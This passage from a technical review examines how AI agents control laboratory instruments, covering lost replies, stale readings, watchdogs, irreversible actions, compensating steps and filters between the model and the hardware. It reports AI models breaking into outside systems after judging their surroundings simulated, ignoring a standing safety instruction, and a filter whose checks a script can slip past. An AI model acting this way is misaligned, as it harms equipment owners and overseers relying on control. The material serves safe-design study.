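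Power cuts make this harder, because the record has to be in storage that survives them. If the controller records the number before it pumps and the power fails in between, it will later confirm a dose that it never delivered. If it records the number afterwards, it may deliver the dose twice. In a careful design, the controller writes "started" before the action and "finished" after it. If it restarts and finds only "started", it reports the outcome as unknown, and someone has to look at the vessel. This kind of storage also wears out. The ATmega's is rated for about 100,000 writes, so at one command a minute a single memory cell would reach its rating in about ten weeks, unless the program spreads the writes over many cells.

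The number also has to identify the intended step, not the message. After a timeout, a model will often write a new tool call. If the gateway gives every call it receives a new number, the pump treats the retry as a new dose. Du and colleagues address the related problem of matching late results to the jobs that produced them. In their system, the agent's software generates a job number and shows it to the model. A retry could include the same number.

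Job numbers also help keep the agent from mistaking slow work for a failure. A scan can take hours, so a tool that waits for it to finish will probably time out, and the agent may then start a second scan. Du and colleagues suggest that the software wait for a set time and then return the job number and the status "executing" while the scan continues. In the trapped-ion laboratory, the agent gets a run identifier as soon as it submits an experiment and then keeps checking the status until the run ends.

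Wang and colleagues have another safeguard that partly protects against duplicates. Their filter gives each automatically approved call a single-use token tied to its exact contents, so a second copy of the same message has no valid token. But the filter also stores its approval of each script, so an identical script passes without another simulation if the agent submits it again. The tokens therefore block accidental copies but don't stop an agent from resubmitting a script after drawing the wrong conclusion from a lost reply.

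Many instruments run software that their owners cannot change. In that case, the gateway can keep the list of command numbers and filter out repeated commands from the agent. If a reply is lost between the gateway and the instrument, only a measurement will show whether the instrument carried out the command.

### Stale readings

Old readings stay in the agent's conversation as text alongside new ones, so the model may use a temperature from twenty minutes ago instead of the current one. The gateway can make this worse if it answers a request with a stored value to save time.

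A frozen reading looks just like a steady one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* records that displays in the control room and computer room of the Turkey Point plant in Florida stopped updating on the evening of 7 March. An operator noticed, but an agent that receives the same plausible number at every turn has little reason to suspect a fault.

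The simplest protection against acting on old readings is a counter that the controller raises by one with each new measurement and sends with the value. If the counter has not changed, the reading is old. The counter takes a byte or two and, unlike a timestamp, needs no clock. The gateway can also refuse a command based on a reading older than a set limit. When a decision depends on a fast-changing value, the agent can include a condition in the command ("lower the setpoint to 60 if the sample is still above 90") for the controller to check before acting. Most simple devices cannot do this because their controllers' programs do not accept conditions.

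The software can also trim the conversation. On one Argonne instrument, it gives the model the purpose of the experiment, the current settings and the last ten events instead of the full transcript. This keeps old values from accumulating, but Du and colleagues note that the model can't use anything missing from the record in later decisions. If a scientist warned eleven events ago that a stage sticks near one end, and nobody saved the warning as a setting, the model will not have it.

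### Several clients, one device

An instrument often accepts commands from more than one program. An agent may lower a microscope stage while a technician's script raises it, and both receive confirmation that their command succeeded. An agent's own commands can also conflict, because many models can request several tools in one message and the software may run them at the same time. For example, opening a centrifuge's lid and starting its spin are each sensible alone, but the centrifuge should not do both at once.

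Du and colleagues warn that parallel calls can have unpredictable consequences on real instruments. They recommend busy guards, which mark an instrument as unavailable while it works and reject further commands to it. Argonne's accelerator software already does something similar with "run-control" variables, which flag hardware that another process is modifying and prevent new automated processes from starting.

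A busy guard has to check the flag and claim the instrument in a single step. Otherwise two parallel calls can both read the flag as free and go ahead. The usual solution is to pass everything through one worker that handles one operation at a time. Several Argonne instruments use a program called the Bluesky Queue Server for this. It has a single slot for scans and for commands that change a device, so it refuses if the agent tries to move a motor during a scan. Requests to read a value run in the background, so the agent can still check the motor's position.

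This guard covers only commands that pass through the server. An operator who moves the motor from another program, or a script that talks directly to the underlying control system, bypasses it. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a shared lock, as close to the hardware as possible, that any agent, graphical program or script must hold before changing anything. The lock should record its owner, let an operator revoke it, and expire if the owner fails.

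The agent's delay also makes it hard to choose the lock's expiry time. A 10-second lock lasts through one 6.5-second turn but not two. If the agent needs a second turn, another client can take the lock, and the agent's command then arrives while that client is working. A longer expiry time prevents this but leaves the instrument idle for longer after a crash. A better solution is to give each new owner a higher number and have the device refuse commands that carry a lower one. The number takes only a few bytes, but again the device's program has to support it.

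### Readings that report the command

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure, as designed, and then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours.

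Emergency pumps had started automatically. The operators, worried that the system was overfilling, cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. This left much of the core without water and severely damaged it. If the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open.

An agent that writes 80 to a setpoint and reads 80 back is in the same position as those operators. It may be worse off, because the gateway reduces the light to a line of text such as "valve: closed". The device's owner could change this to the more accurate "close signal sent" at no cost. Checking whether the valve has closed requires a position switch on the valve or a measurement of something that depends on it, such as the flow in the pipe beyond.

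It helps to decide before each command which independent measurement should change, and how soon. After a command to turn off the heater, for example, the sample should stop warming within a few seconds. If it doesn't, the command has failed, even if the reply indicated success. Similarly, QuEra's recovery program could report success only after checking both the lock and the absolute wavelength.

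More sensors might not have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, however. The operators had other signs that the valve was open and did not heed them. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged the alarms ran more than two hours behind. An agent could probably sort through 100 alarms faster than a person, but it would do no better than the operators with a log that was two hours old. Several instruments also went off their scales. Many digital sensors return their maximum value when this happens, and an agent can easily mistake that value for a real measurement.

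### Simulated or real

A good simulator offers the same tools as the instrument it imitates and returns the same kind of text, so an agent may be unable to tell which one it is operating. If it mistakes the simulator for the instrument, it may report simulated results as real measurements. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because the agent may try things that it would never knowingly risk on real equipment. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and broke into outside systems.

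To avoid relying on the agent's judgement, the owner of the equipment can run the simulator on a network with no route to the hardware, and make the real device require credentials that the agent does not have during practice. The owner can also give the agent a standing instruction to treat every device as real, but this slows practice, and the diode trial showed that an agent may not follow it.

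Even a simulator that resembles the device can miss behaviour that matters when people use it to approve commands. Wang and colleagues run each of the agent's scripts in a simulator before it reaches the ion trap. The simulated photon counter always returns zero, as if the ion were dark, whereas the real count varies. If a script does one thing for a dark ion and another for a bright one, the check runs only the dark branch. Testing every path quickly becomes impractical, since ten measurements with two outcomes each give 1,024. The filter rejects scripts whose code visibly branches on a count, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the same logic in a less obvious form may get through. Their own calibration scripts avoided the problem because they fixed every hardware operation before taking any measurement.

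### Silence

The device receives no commands when the link fails completely, but also when the agent has no changes to make. To distinguish the two cases, the gateway sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals even when it has no new command. Each heartbeat resets a timer in the controller, called a watchdog. If the timer runs out, the controller starts the response the designer chose.

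Acting after fewer missed heartbeats gives a larger safety margin but causes more false alarms. In the heater example, the sample takes 7.5 seconds to heat from 85 to 100 degrees. With a heartbeat every second and a watchdog that acts after three misses, the sample reaches at most 91 degrees before the heater goes off. If the network loses 1% of messages at random, this watchdog would raise a false alarm about every 12 days, while one that acts after two misses would raise one about every three hours. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so false alarms would be more frequent than this. Frequent false alarms are also a safety problem, because people are tempted to switch off a watchdog that keeps ruining their experiments.

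It also matters which program sends the heartbeat. If the gateway sends it automatically, the message shows that the gateway is running, but the agent could have crashed an hour ago. If the agent has to send it, the watchdog's timeout must be longer than the agent's slowest turn, which is far too long for the heater. The solution is to use two timers, a fast one in the controller that monitors the gateway and a slower one on the gateway that monitors the agent. Most microcontrollers have built-in timers, so the fast one usually needs no extra hardware.

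Too many messages can also make a device stop responding. *Cyber Security at Civil Nuclear Facilities*, a 2015 report from the London policy institute Chatham House, describes a 2006 incident at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in which excess network traffic apparently caused a PLC and the pumps that circulate water through a reactor to fail. Operators had to shut the reactor down manually. An agent that requests the status every second and retries every timeout adds the same kind of traffic. Du and colleagues recommend limiting how often the agent sends commands, and suggest a dedicated gateway where a facility can limit the agent's traffic separately from everyone else's.

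What the device should do when the watchdog runs out depends on the equipment. It can hold its last output, stop, or move to a safe state that someone has worked out beforehand:

| | Hold the last output | Stop | Move to a chosen safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater, on at 85 degrees | Passes 100 in 7.5 seconds | Usually safe, though the sample may spoil | Heater off, stirrer still running |
| Cooling pump | Safe only if the last speed was high enough | The equipment it cools overheats | Full speed, with the heat source off |
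| Incubator with live cells | Temperature drifts with the room | Cells cool and may die over some hours | Local thermostat at 37 °C, plus an alarm |

Switching off during an outage is right for the heater, wrong for the pump and slowly harmful for the incubator. Holding the last *output* is also different from holding the last *setpoint*. A heater that holds its last power level will keep warming the sample, but if it holds its last setpoint, a local thermostat will stop it at that temperature. With a sensible setpoint, the experiment can continue through a short outage. If the agent's last command was a mistake, though, the thermostat will hold the wrong temperature, which is why the incubator in the table returns to 37 °C rather than the last value it received.

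The safe state can also change during a job. A cooling pump has to keep running after the heat source shuts down, until the equipment is cool. A robot arm can usually stop safely where it is, but not halfway through pouring a liquid.

If a network stores the agent's commands during an outage, it may deliver them all at once when the link returns, long after they made sense. The device should discard these old commands and stay in its safe state until the agent has taken new readings and sent a new command.

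### When zero means "no data"

A missing signal affects the device even if no one has chosen what the effect should be. NRC (2008) training material describes a reactor control system in which −10 volts fully closes a valve and +10 volts fully opens it. Zero volts puts the valve half open, so a dead signal has the same effect as a command to open it halfway. Many industrial sensors avoid this ambiguity by sending a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. The lowest valid reading is 4 milliamps, so zero current can only mean a fault, such as a broken wire. Software can do the same by marking a value as missing instead of filling in a zero.

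A shutdown at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia on 7 March 2008 is a well-known example of a safety system treating missing data as a sign of danger. Krebs (2008) reported in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* that an engineer had updated a computer on the plant's business network. The update synchronised data with a control system, and when the computer restarted, it reset the control system's data. Safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in water and shut the reactor down for 48 hours. Chatham House, citing Krebs, gives the same account and adds that the water level in the data briefly fell to zero.

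According to the NRC's notice from the day of the shutdown, the water level in the reactor really did fall, so the alarm was not false. The unit was at full power when it lost its supply of feedwater, which replaces the water the reactor turns to steam. The level in the reactor vessel fell to about 60 inches below the gauge's zero mark, leaving some 90 inches of water above the fuel. The reactor shut down because the water was low, and emergency pumps restored the level. The notice lists the cause of the lost feedwater as still under investigation. The reset may have disturbed the equipment that supplies the water, which would fit both accounts, but the notice does not confirm this. Hatch is therefore poor evidence that false alarms from missing data are expensive, although the general point is plausible.

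A plant spokeswoman did confirm a different problem to Krebs, saying the engineer did not know that restarting the business computer would force a reset on the control system. Technicians already knew the two systems were communicating but had not yet acted on it. The gateway between an agent and a device can cause the same problem if its driver starts with every variable at zero and copies those zeros to the device. A routine restart then sends a batch of commands that neither the agent nor any person chose. After a restart, the driver should read the device's current values before it writes anything.

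## Which physical actions cannot be undone, and what can take the place of rollback?

After a bad restart like that, the gateway can restore every variable's earlier value in a fraction of a second, but a sample that has spent a minute at the wrong temperature may already be spoiled.

### Why software can go back

Rollback means returning a system to an exact earlier state. A database can do this because it keeps what it replaces. It groups changes into transactions, each of which it either completes or cancels as a whole. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes two ways to cancel one. With logging, the database saves each old value in a history file and copies it back if the transaction fails partway. A version-based system never overwrites anything. It keeps a list of each item's values with the period in which each was current, and cancels a change by marking the newest value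 as invalid. Disk snapshots and the version history of a program's code also depend on keeping the old state.

Gray excluded some actions from rollback from the start. He called an action "real" if nobody can undo it, and gave cash dispensers and aeroplane wings as examples. In an interview 25 years later, The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006), he added that you can't un-drill a hole in a piece of metal.

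*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for an AI agent to restore an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without help, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the changed state. A protein sample that an agent has overheated fails the first two. The gateway recorded "25 degrees" but not the shape of the molecules. Writing 25 again restores only the setpoint, because no command folds the molecules back.

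Restoring a saved state can also do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased the second writer's work in all four test files, while a procedure that merged the versions kept it. Restoring an instrument's snapshot could likewise erase a calibration correction that a technician has made since.

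The software that runs agents offers little help in countering their effects on the outside world. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) reviewed public reports on 38 such products and 12 research systems. Nearly all the products had sandboxing and human approval, but none offered a way to counter those effects. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works and reports that undoing external effects is rarer still.

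### What cannot be put back

Some actions use material up. A destructive test consumes its sample, and a second sample helps only if there is one. Others leave the material in place but change it, as when two liquids mix or a strong laser bleaches a fluorescent dye. Virginie Ruetten, who images zebrafish at Janelia, values the Model Hardware Standard's limits partly because they prevent an agent from bleaching a sample this way, according to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*

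Equipment can break suddenly, as when a microscope tip hits a surface, or wear out slowly. A single pump movement barely wears the seal, but an agent can order thousands of movements in a night. The agent cannot undo either kind of damage, though the owner can usually buy a new part.

A bad software update can leave a controller unable to start. The agent then cannot send a correction because the controller that would receive it isn't running, so someone has to go to the device with a cable.

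Closing a valve stops more gas from escaping but doesn't bring back what has already escaped. The same is true of heat, pressure and light. If the laser diode from the earlier trial flashes at someone's eye, the light reaches it long before the agent's next turn.

Living cells and radioactive tracers change as time passes, so a pause cannot always be undone. Fluorine-18, a common tracer in medical scans, loses half its activity in about 110 minutes, so a ten-hour pause leaves roughly 2%. Plates of liquid also dry out. When Tetsuwan measured 9,143 dispenses to improve its model of pipetting precision, it found that about a third of the variation came from evaporation at the edges of the plates. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of agents that change course partway through a task, treats elapsed time as unrecoverable and leaves it out of the state because it plays no part in rollback decisions.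 That is reasonable for files but not for samples like these. Pausing overnight for approval, as Claude sometimes did at QuEra, is therefore not safe for every sample.

### The laser that looks locked

Reversing a command may not reverse its effect, even when nothing has broken. QuEra compares its laser to a ball on a see-saw, where the ball's position is the laser's frequency and the tilt is the tuning knob. The laser's internal filters favour certain wavelengths, which act as dips where the ball can rest. A large enough jolt throws the ball into a different dip, and levelling the see-saw does not bring it back. The laser then stays stable at the wrong frequency while appearing to be locked.

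In a system with hysteresis, the state depends on the path the controls have taken as well as their current settings. Suppose a laser jumps to the wrong frequency when its control knob goes above 3, and jumps back only when the knob goes below −3.

| Knob | Laser |
|---|---|
| 0, at the start | Right frequency |
| 4, after a disturbance | Wrong frequency |
| 0, after the agent "undoes" the change | Wrong frequency |
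| −4, after a deliberate sweep | Right frequency |
| 0, at the end | Right frequency |

The knob is at 0 three times, but one of those times the laser is in the wrong state. A record of the knob settings therefore doesn't reliably show the laser's state.

The sweep in QuEra's recovery program follows the lower half of the table. The program still has to check the absolute wavelength afterwards, because a lock signal alone doesn't show whether the lock is on the right dip or a neighbouring one.

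In QuEra's tuning run, going back to the previous setting was enough to recover from a lost lock because the laser had never jumped to another frequency. After a jump, restoring the 12 settings would probably have left the laser locked at the wrong frequency.

An action can still be undone if hysteresis is the only obstacle, but returning to the original state takes a longer path than leaving it did, and the agent has to know that path.

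### Retrying in the same well

Retrying after an error is an ordinary habit in software, but it made a physical problem worse at Genentech, where Claude was choosing pipetting speeds for a test that measures protein concentration. The protein solution was viscous and formed bubbles, which change the volume a pipette tip draws, interfere with the sensor that finds the liquid's surface, and distort the final optical reading. According to noze, Claude responded to a bubble error by trying again in the same well with different settings, which agitated the liquid and made more bubbles.

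After people explained the cause and told Claude to move to a clean well and mix less, it did so for the rest of the run. The team saved the lesson as reusable instructions.

Retrying works well in a database because the system first removes every trace of the failed attempt. A failed pipetting step leaves traces in the well, so the second attempt starts from a worse position than the first. Here the agent knew that the step had failed but did not know that the failure had changed the liquid. This differs from a lost acknowledgement, where the first attempt may have succeeded.

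Manufacturers have written some of this knowledge down. Agilent's *Assay development guidelines* advise against mixing in a well that the robot will draw from several times. The software calculates the mixing volume from the well's starting volume, so the robot may later try to mix more liquid than remains and introduce bubbles. A note like this in the device's description might have helped Claude, although a description covers only the failures its writer thought of. A more general precaution is to limit retries in the same vessel to one or two and require a new measurement before each. Genentech's case is a single incident, and no published count shows how often agents make this kind of mistake.

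### Compensating actions

Database researchers faced a milder version of the problem in the 1980s with jobs that ran for hours or days. A database normally locks the data a transaction uses until the transaction ends, so a long job blocks everyone else. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting the job into short transactions, T1 to Tn, each of which finishes and releases its data. For every step that may need reversing, the programmer also writes a compensating transaction, C1 for T1 and so on. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

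- T1, T2, …, Tn, if everything works
- T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1, if the job stops after step j

*Sagas* gives the example of an airline booking. To cancel a reserved seat, the system subtracts one from the current number of reservations. It cannot write back the old number, because other customers may have booked in the meantime. Compensation therefore undoes an action's intended effect without restoring the exact earlier state, a distinction that *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* later made precise.

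A pipetting job can follow the same plan until the sample is added. Suppose T1 puts a clean plate on the deck, T2 adds buffer, T3 adds the sample and T4 heats the plate. C1 removes the plate, and C2 draws off the buffer, leaving a thin film. There is no C3 because a pipette cannot separate the sample from the buffer. Garcia-Molina and Salem also describe forward recovery, in which the system completes the remaining steps instead of going back. After T3, this is often the better option, but the robot can also keep the plate cold until someone decides what to do.

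Because there is no C3 to compensate for T3, the agent should settle as much as possible before T3. It can check that the heater works, the reader is free and the plate is the right way round while a mistake would waste only some buffer. This approach, called staged commitment, puts reversible steps first, delays irreversible ones, and requires fresh evidence before each irreversible step. Carnegie Mellon's system did part of this when it refused to move any device after the team removed or rotated a plate.

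Compensation can fail too. Garcia-Molina and Salem note that if a compensating transaction has a bug, the system can neither go back nor finish. They suggest using a backup version or having a programmer repair the bug, and say the delay does little harm because the job holds no locks while it waits. On a lab bench, however, the waiting job occupies the robot and the sample ages. Their system also stores the compensating code before it could be needed. The physical counterpart is to have the clean tube, the empty waste container or the neutralising solution on the deck before the job begins.

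*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents. It calls for a compensating instruction for every action that has side effects, and explicit authorisation for any such action that lacks one. It acknowledges that current production systems fall furthest short of its design in this respect.

### Preparing for a step with no way back

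Rehearsal in simulation uses no material and can reveal errors of order, reach and volume, such as the missing beaker in the colour-mixing trial. But a simulation includes only the physics that someone put into it, and probably few simulators of pipetting robots include foam. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, treat the result of a simulated branch as evidence only about the simulator's model.

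Rehearsing with inexpensive stand-in materials tests a protocol under real physics. Merck Millipore recommends that users of its pipetting workstation practise a protocol with no liquid, or with water or buffer, and Carnegie Mellon used a dye in place of a drug. The stand-in has to share the property that causes trouble. At Genentech, Claude settled on a pipetting speed for water that was 14 times the speed for the protein solution, so a speed that works in a rehearsal with water could fill the real sample with bubbles. A cheap protein would be a better test. Merck Millipore's practice runs also shorten the waiting times, which would hide any effect of evaporation.

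An agent can limit how far it overshoots by taking small steps and reading a measurement after each before continuing. If it searches for an unknown threshold in steps of 1 milliamp, it overshoots by at most 1 milliamp, provided the effect is immediate. Reaching the diode's 12-milliamp threshold takes 12 measurements, or 120 with steps a tenth as large. Repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 50 milliamps would locate the threshold to within 1 milliamp in six measurements, but the first would be at 25 milliamps, about twice the threshold.

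Even the smallest steps eventually cross the threshold unless another measurement shows beforehand that it is near. In the physicist's one successful run, a limit on the light level served as that warning. Some actions, such as piercing a seal, cannot be divided into steps.

Dividing a sample into portions gives the agent more than one attempt. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of failure, all three of three portions will fail one time in 1,000. But attempts by the same agent are rarely independent. An agent that has misunderstood the procedure will probably spoil all three in the same way, so the chance of losing everything is closer to one in ten. It therefore makes sense to keep one portion where the robot cannot reach it, and to have a person look at the first failure before the agent uses the next portion. If the sample is very small, each portion may be too small to measure.

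Controllers usually guard against a bad update by storing two copies of the firmware, the program the chip runs. An update goes into the unused half of storage while the old version keeps running. A small startup program checks that the new copy is complete and starts it on trial. If the new version doesn't confirm within a set time that it is working, the watchdog restarts the chip and the startup program returns to the old version.

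Keeping two versions on the chip halves the space for each, to less than 16 kB on the ATmega chip from the first section. It doesn't protect the startup program, and the old version may be unable to read settings the new one has converted. A new version can also start normally, confirm that it works, and then turn a motor the wrong way. The trial should therefore include a harmless movement and a sensor reading, with no sample on the machine. The chip controls nothing while it restarts, so the equipment has to be in its safe state before the update begins.

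### Can an agent estimate reversibility for itself?

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, researchers have tried to teach agents which actions they can undo. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret et al., 2021) defines an action's degree of reversibility within K steps as the highest probability, over all possible ways of acting afterwards, that the agent returns to its starting state in that many steps. The value ranges from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (fully reversible). For QuEra's laser after a jump, it is close to 0 if the agent may only turn the knob back, and close to 1 if the agent has enough steps for the full sweep. QuEra's 99.3% recovery rate is in effect a measurement of this probability for one way of acting and seven kinds of disturbance.

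Calculating the exact value is usually impractical, so Grinsztajn and colleagues train a neural network to predict which of two observations came first. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) compares a dropped glass with a bouncing rubber ball. The glass is always whole before it is broken, but the ball can be high or low first. If the network assigns a very high probability to one order, the method treats the change between the two observations as irreversible.

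One version of the method penalises irreversible actions and another blocks them. With blocking, even an agent that chose its actions at random reached the maximum score of 50,000 on a simulated pole-balancing task, where standard learning agents typically scored under 3,000. Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, is a better guide to laboratory work. Only about 1% of its actions are irreversible, but Ferret estimates that half the levels require at least one, so a perfect block would make those levels impossible. The agent with the penalty solved nearly all the levels.

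The method transfers poorly to laboratory work. Grinsztajn and colleagues warn that if an agent always visits one state before another, the network may treat that order as a physical law. Laboratory protocols run in the same order nearly every time. The network also needs examples of glasses breaking before it can learn that they break.

Later work has partly reduced the human effort that learning requires. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the agent estimates whether it has reached a state it cannot leave, and asks for help if so. Training needs few labels from people, because once a run becomes irreversible it stays so. A person can find the step where this happens by checking the middle of the run, then the middle of the half that contains it, and so on, which takes about ten checks for a run of 1,000 steps.

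*Learning to Undo* (2025) combined an estimate of reversibility with an explicit rollback and cut catastrophic failures by more than 99% in two benchmark environments. Its tests showed that most of the benefit came from the rollback, and that using the estimate without it did harm. This is discouraging for physical devices, which lack rollback. The paper leaves real-world equivalents to future work.

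*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives language-model agents a hand-written list of which tool reverses which, instead of having them learn it. Before the agent changes anything, a gate looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse the change, scores the sequence by its weakest step, and refuses the change if the score is below 0.80. In tests of six models on simulated customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies, average task reward rose with the gate in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and area. The strongest model overall, Qwen3.5-27B, did worse in all three areas, and its score in the shop tasks fell from 0.383 to 0.173. Kang and colleagues note that task reward doesn't measure prevented harm, so some of the loss may have been justified. Still, as in Sokoban, a gate that refuses every irreversible action blocks a good part of the work the agent is meant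 to do.

### Ten commands of a pipetting robot

A laboratory device has few commands, so its owner can classify them by hand and require confirmation only for those that cannot be undone. Asking for confirmation less often reduces interruptions but can miss more harmful actions, as Waghmare and Sufi's records of software agents show. Over 1,209 harmless runs, a rule that asked only about high-severity actions would have interrupted 1,087 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on reading and writing. But in 29 runs where an attacker had manipulated the agent, the high-severity rule would have stopped 9 of the harmful actions, compared with 18 for the simpler rule.

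Their five classes run from "no effect" to "irreversible". Changes to physical state generally fall into the fourth, "hard to recover", which requires confirmation every time. That is too strict for a pipetting robot, which would have to ask for confirmation at least 96 times to fill a standard 96-well plate. The illustrative table sorts ten commands more finely, assuming a 20-microlitre sample in a single tube.

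| Command | Way back | Cost if wrong | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the deck temperature | Not needed | None | None |
| Move the arm to a free position | Move it back | Seconds, unless it hits something | Known position and a clear path |
| Heat the empty block to 80 °C | Let it cool | Some minutes | Nothing on the block |
| Add buffer to an empty well | Draw it off, or use another well | One well | The well is empty and the buffer is right |
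| Install new firmware | Return to the stored copy | A visit by a technician if that fails | Second copy present, device in its safe state |
| Mix a protein solution | Wait for bubbles to clear, or move to a clean well | Time and perhaps the well | Volume left in the well, a speed tested on protein |
| "Read" the concentration, using 2 microlitres | None | A tenth of the sample | Volume left, no earlier reading that would do |
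| Throw away a used plate | None in practice | Everything on it | Results saved and checked, no unique sample on the plate |
| Heat the filled plate to 80 °C | None for heat-sensitive samples | The whole plate | Contents of every well, a second temperature sensor |
| Add the whole sample to a reagent | None | The experiment | Right tube, right reagent, successful rehearsal |

The owner has to judge the severity of each action separately from whether it can be undone. The arm can return to where it was, but it can hit someone's hand on the way.

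The two heating commands send the same number to the same address. They are at opposite ends of the table only because the contents of the block differ, so the gateway has to keep track of what is on the deck or treat every heating command as the dangerous one. Waghmare and Sufi's system treats any command it doesn't recognise as irreversible.

Owners will also disagree about how reversible an action is. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the system's draft ratings with AI assistance, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 as harder to reverse than the system had. For a single device, it may help if the person who prepares the samples and the person who wrote the driver rate the actions together.

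The concentration reading shows why they should rate a command by its physical effect, not its name, as *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* also recommends. A tool's description in the Model Context Protocol can include a hint that the tool is read-only, and Waghmare and Sufi's software puts tools with a trusted read-only hint in its "no effect" class. If the driver's author gave the concentration reading that hint because its name begins with "read", an agent could call it without asking. An agent that polled it every 6.5 seconds, as it might poll a thermometer, would use up the sample in just over a minute.

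## What can a checkpoint between the model and the device catch?

A checkpoint would probably let those repeated concentration readings through, because each command is valid and only the effect on the sample is harmful. It works best on commands that are wrong in any circumstances, and these are easiest to catch in the definition of the tool that the agent calls.

### Bounds in the tool definition

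In the electron microscope software that dos Reis and Dravid tested with small local models, each tool has a schema that specifies the type, unit and permitted range of every argument. For example, the stage holding the sample can tilt between −80 and +80 degrees, and an exposure can last from a thousandth of a second to 60 seconds. The server checks every call against the schema before contacting the microscope's own software.

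When told to tilt the stage to 95 degrees, the agent sent that value. The server refused the call with an error that named the argument and the limit of 80, and nothing reached the simulated microscope. The agent then reported the refusal and proposed a value within range. The server checks only the call, so the wording of the prompt doesn't affect the check. In the diode trial, by contrast, safety depended on how the physicist phrased the warning.

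Refusing the call is also better than correcting it. If a server replaced 95 with 80, the microscope would do something nobody requested, and the agent might record the image as taken at 95 degrees.

dos Reis and Dravid call this "bounded execution" and explicitly not safety. In their scheme it is the lowest of four layers, below hardware interlocks, operator approval, and the facility's rules and permissions. They have published results only from a simulator, but a range check is simple enough that this matters less than it would for most safeguards.

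The larger weakness is the choice of range. The diode tool accepted currents up to 400 times the threshold, so its bounds never blocked a command. A heater limited to 100 degrees Celsius will also accept a setting of 72 that the user meant in Fahrenheit.

### Permitted commands with a harmful result

Even well-chosen bounds apply to only one call at a time. If they allow a 60-second exposure, they also allow a hundred of them, which would keep the electron beam on one spot for a total of an hour and 40 minutes and ruin many delicate samples. Two laser channels can each stay within their limits while their combined power damages whatever they both hit.

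A model can also send commands in the wrong order, and the schema cannot catch this because it has no rule about order. One of the local models, qwen2.5:7b, failed up to three of 15 tests because it sometimes rearranged the steps of a task.

One solution is to give the agent tools that each carry out a whole procedure. Du and colleagues recommend a single tool for acquiring images, which takes a list of locations and a step size. Code inside the tool moves the motors, operates the shutter and collects the data in a fixed order. An agent with no separate shutter command cannot open the shutter at the wrong moment. Du and colleagues keep the individual device commands available for diagnosis and setup, where the fixed order may not suit the job. Dos Reis and Dravid also provide standard procedures, which they call skills, but these are written instructions that the agent turns into separate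 calls, so they make the right order more likely without enforcing it.

A checkpoint can also compare a command with the current state of the bench. This can catch faults like the six that Carnegie Mellon's team induced, which noze lists as a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, a device that did not respond and an active emergency stop. A range check would have missed all six, because none was an error in the number the agent sent. But each check needs a sensor or status signal, and someone has to think of the rule beforehand, since a rule about missing plates won't catch a missing beaker.

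This becomes much harder when the agent writes its own programs, which can combine hundreds of operations in ways that nobody listed in advance.

### A filter for programs the agent writes

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues at Duke University and the University of Maryland described a trapped-ion system that is the most detailed published attempt at this problem. Their agent writes programs that set laser frequencies, voltages and pulses. It can connect only to a filter, which runs under its own restricted account on the laboratory's computers and blocks or passes on each call.

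Suppose the agent submits a script that scans a laser across a range of frequencies. Before running the script, the filter checks it against a list of forbidden instructions, mainly those that could affect the host computer. If it finds none, it runs the script in a simulator on a separate machine. The simulator replaces each device with a software model and records, line by line, every hardware operation the script would perform.

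The filter then compares each operation with bounds the operator has set for that particular device, so two lasers of the same type can have different limits. If any value is out of bounds, the filter blocks the whole script. If the script uses a device or function for which the operator has set no bounds, the filter blocks it and refers it to a person, who can add bounds or approve that one call. It does the same if the simulator is unavailable.

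If every operation passes, the filter issues the single-use approval described earlier, which is valid only for the exact contents of that call, so the agent cannot get approval for one script and run an altered version. The filter records every call and decision in an append-only log, so the laboratory can later reconstruct what the agent did and why the filter allowed it.

The filter checks the whole script, so it catches some combinations of calls that checking each call separately would miss. For example, if a loop raises a voltage in small steps until it passes the limit, the simulator records the total. The decision doesn't involve a language model, so the same script and bounds always produce the same answer.

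People would look for ways around a filter that often blocked legitimate work. This one approved all 631 ordinary calibration scripts in a test set. By the 3/*n* rule, that puts its false refusal rate below about 1 in 210 for scripts of this kind. Wang and colleagues designed the filter for an agent that makes mistakes, not one that tries to get past it, and when they attacked it they found gaps they have not yet closed.

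### What the agent achieved

The main experiment traps a calcium ion next to a charged calcium hydroxide molecule. From short prompts, the agent wrote five programs that build on one another. They cool the ions, find the laser frequency that the calcium ion absorbs, cool the ions further, and measure in two ways how well the laser controls the calcium ion. The agent needed no advice on four of the five. For the second cooling stage, the operator asked for more careful measurements and a faster sequence, and the agent rewrote the program, cutting its run time from about 80 milliseconds to 19.

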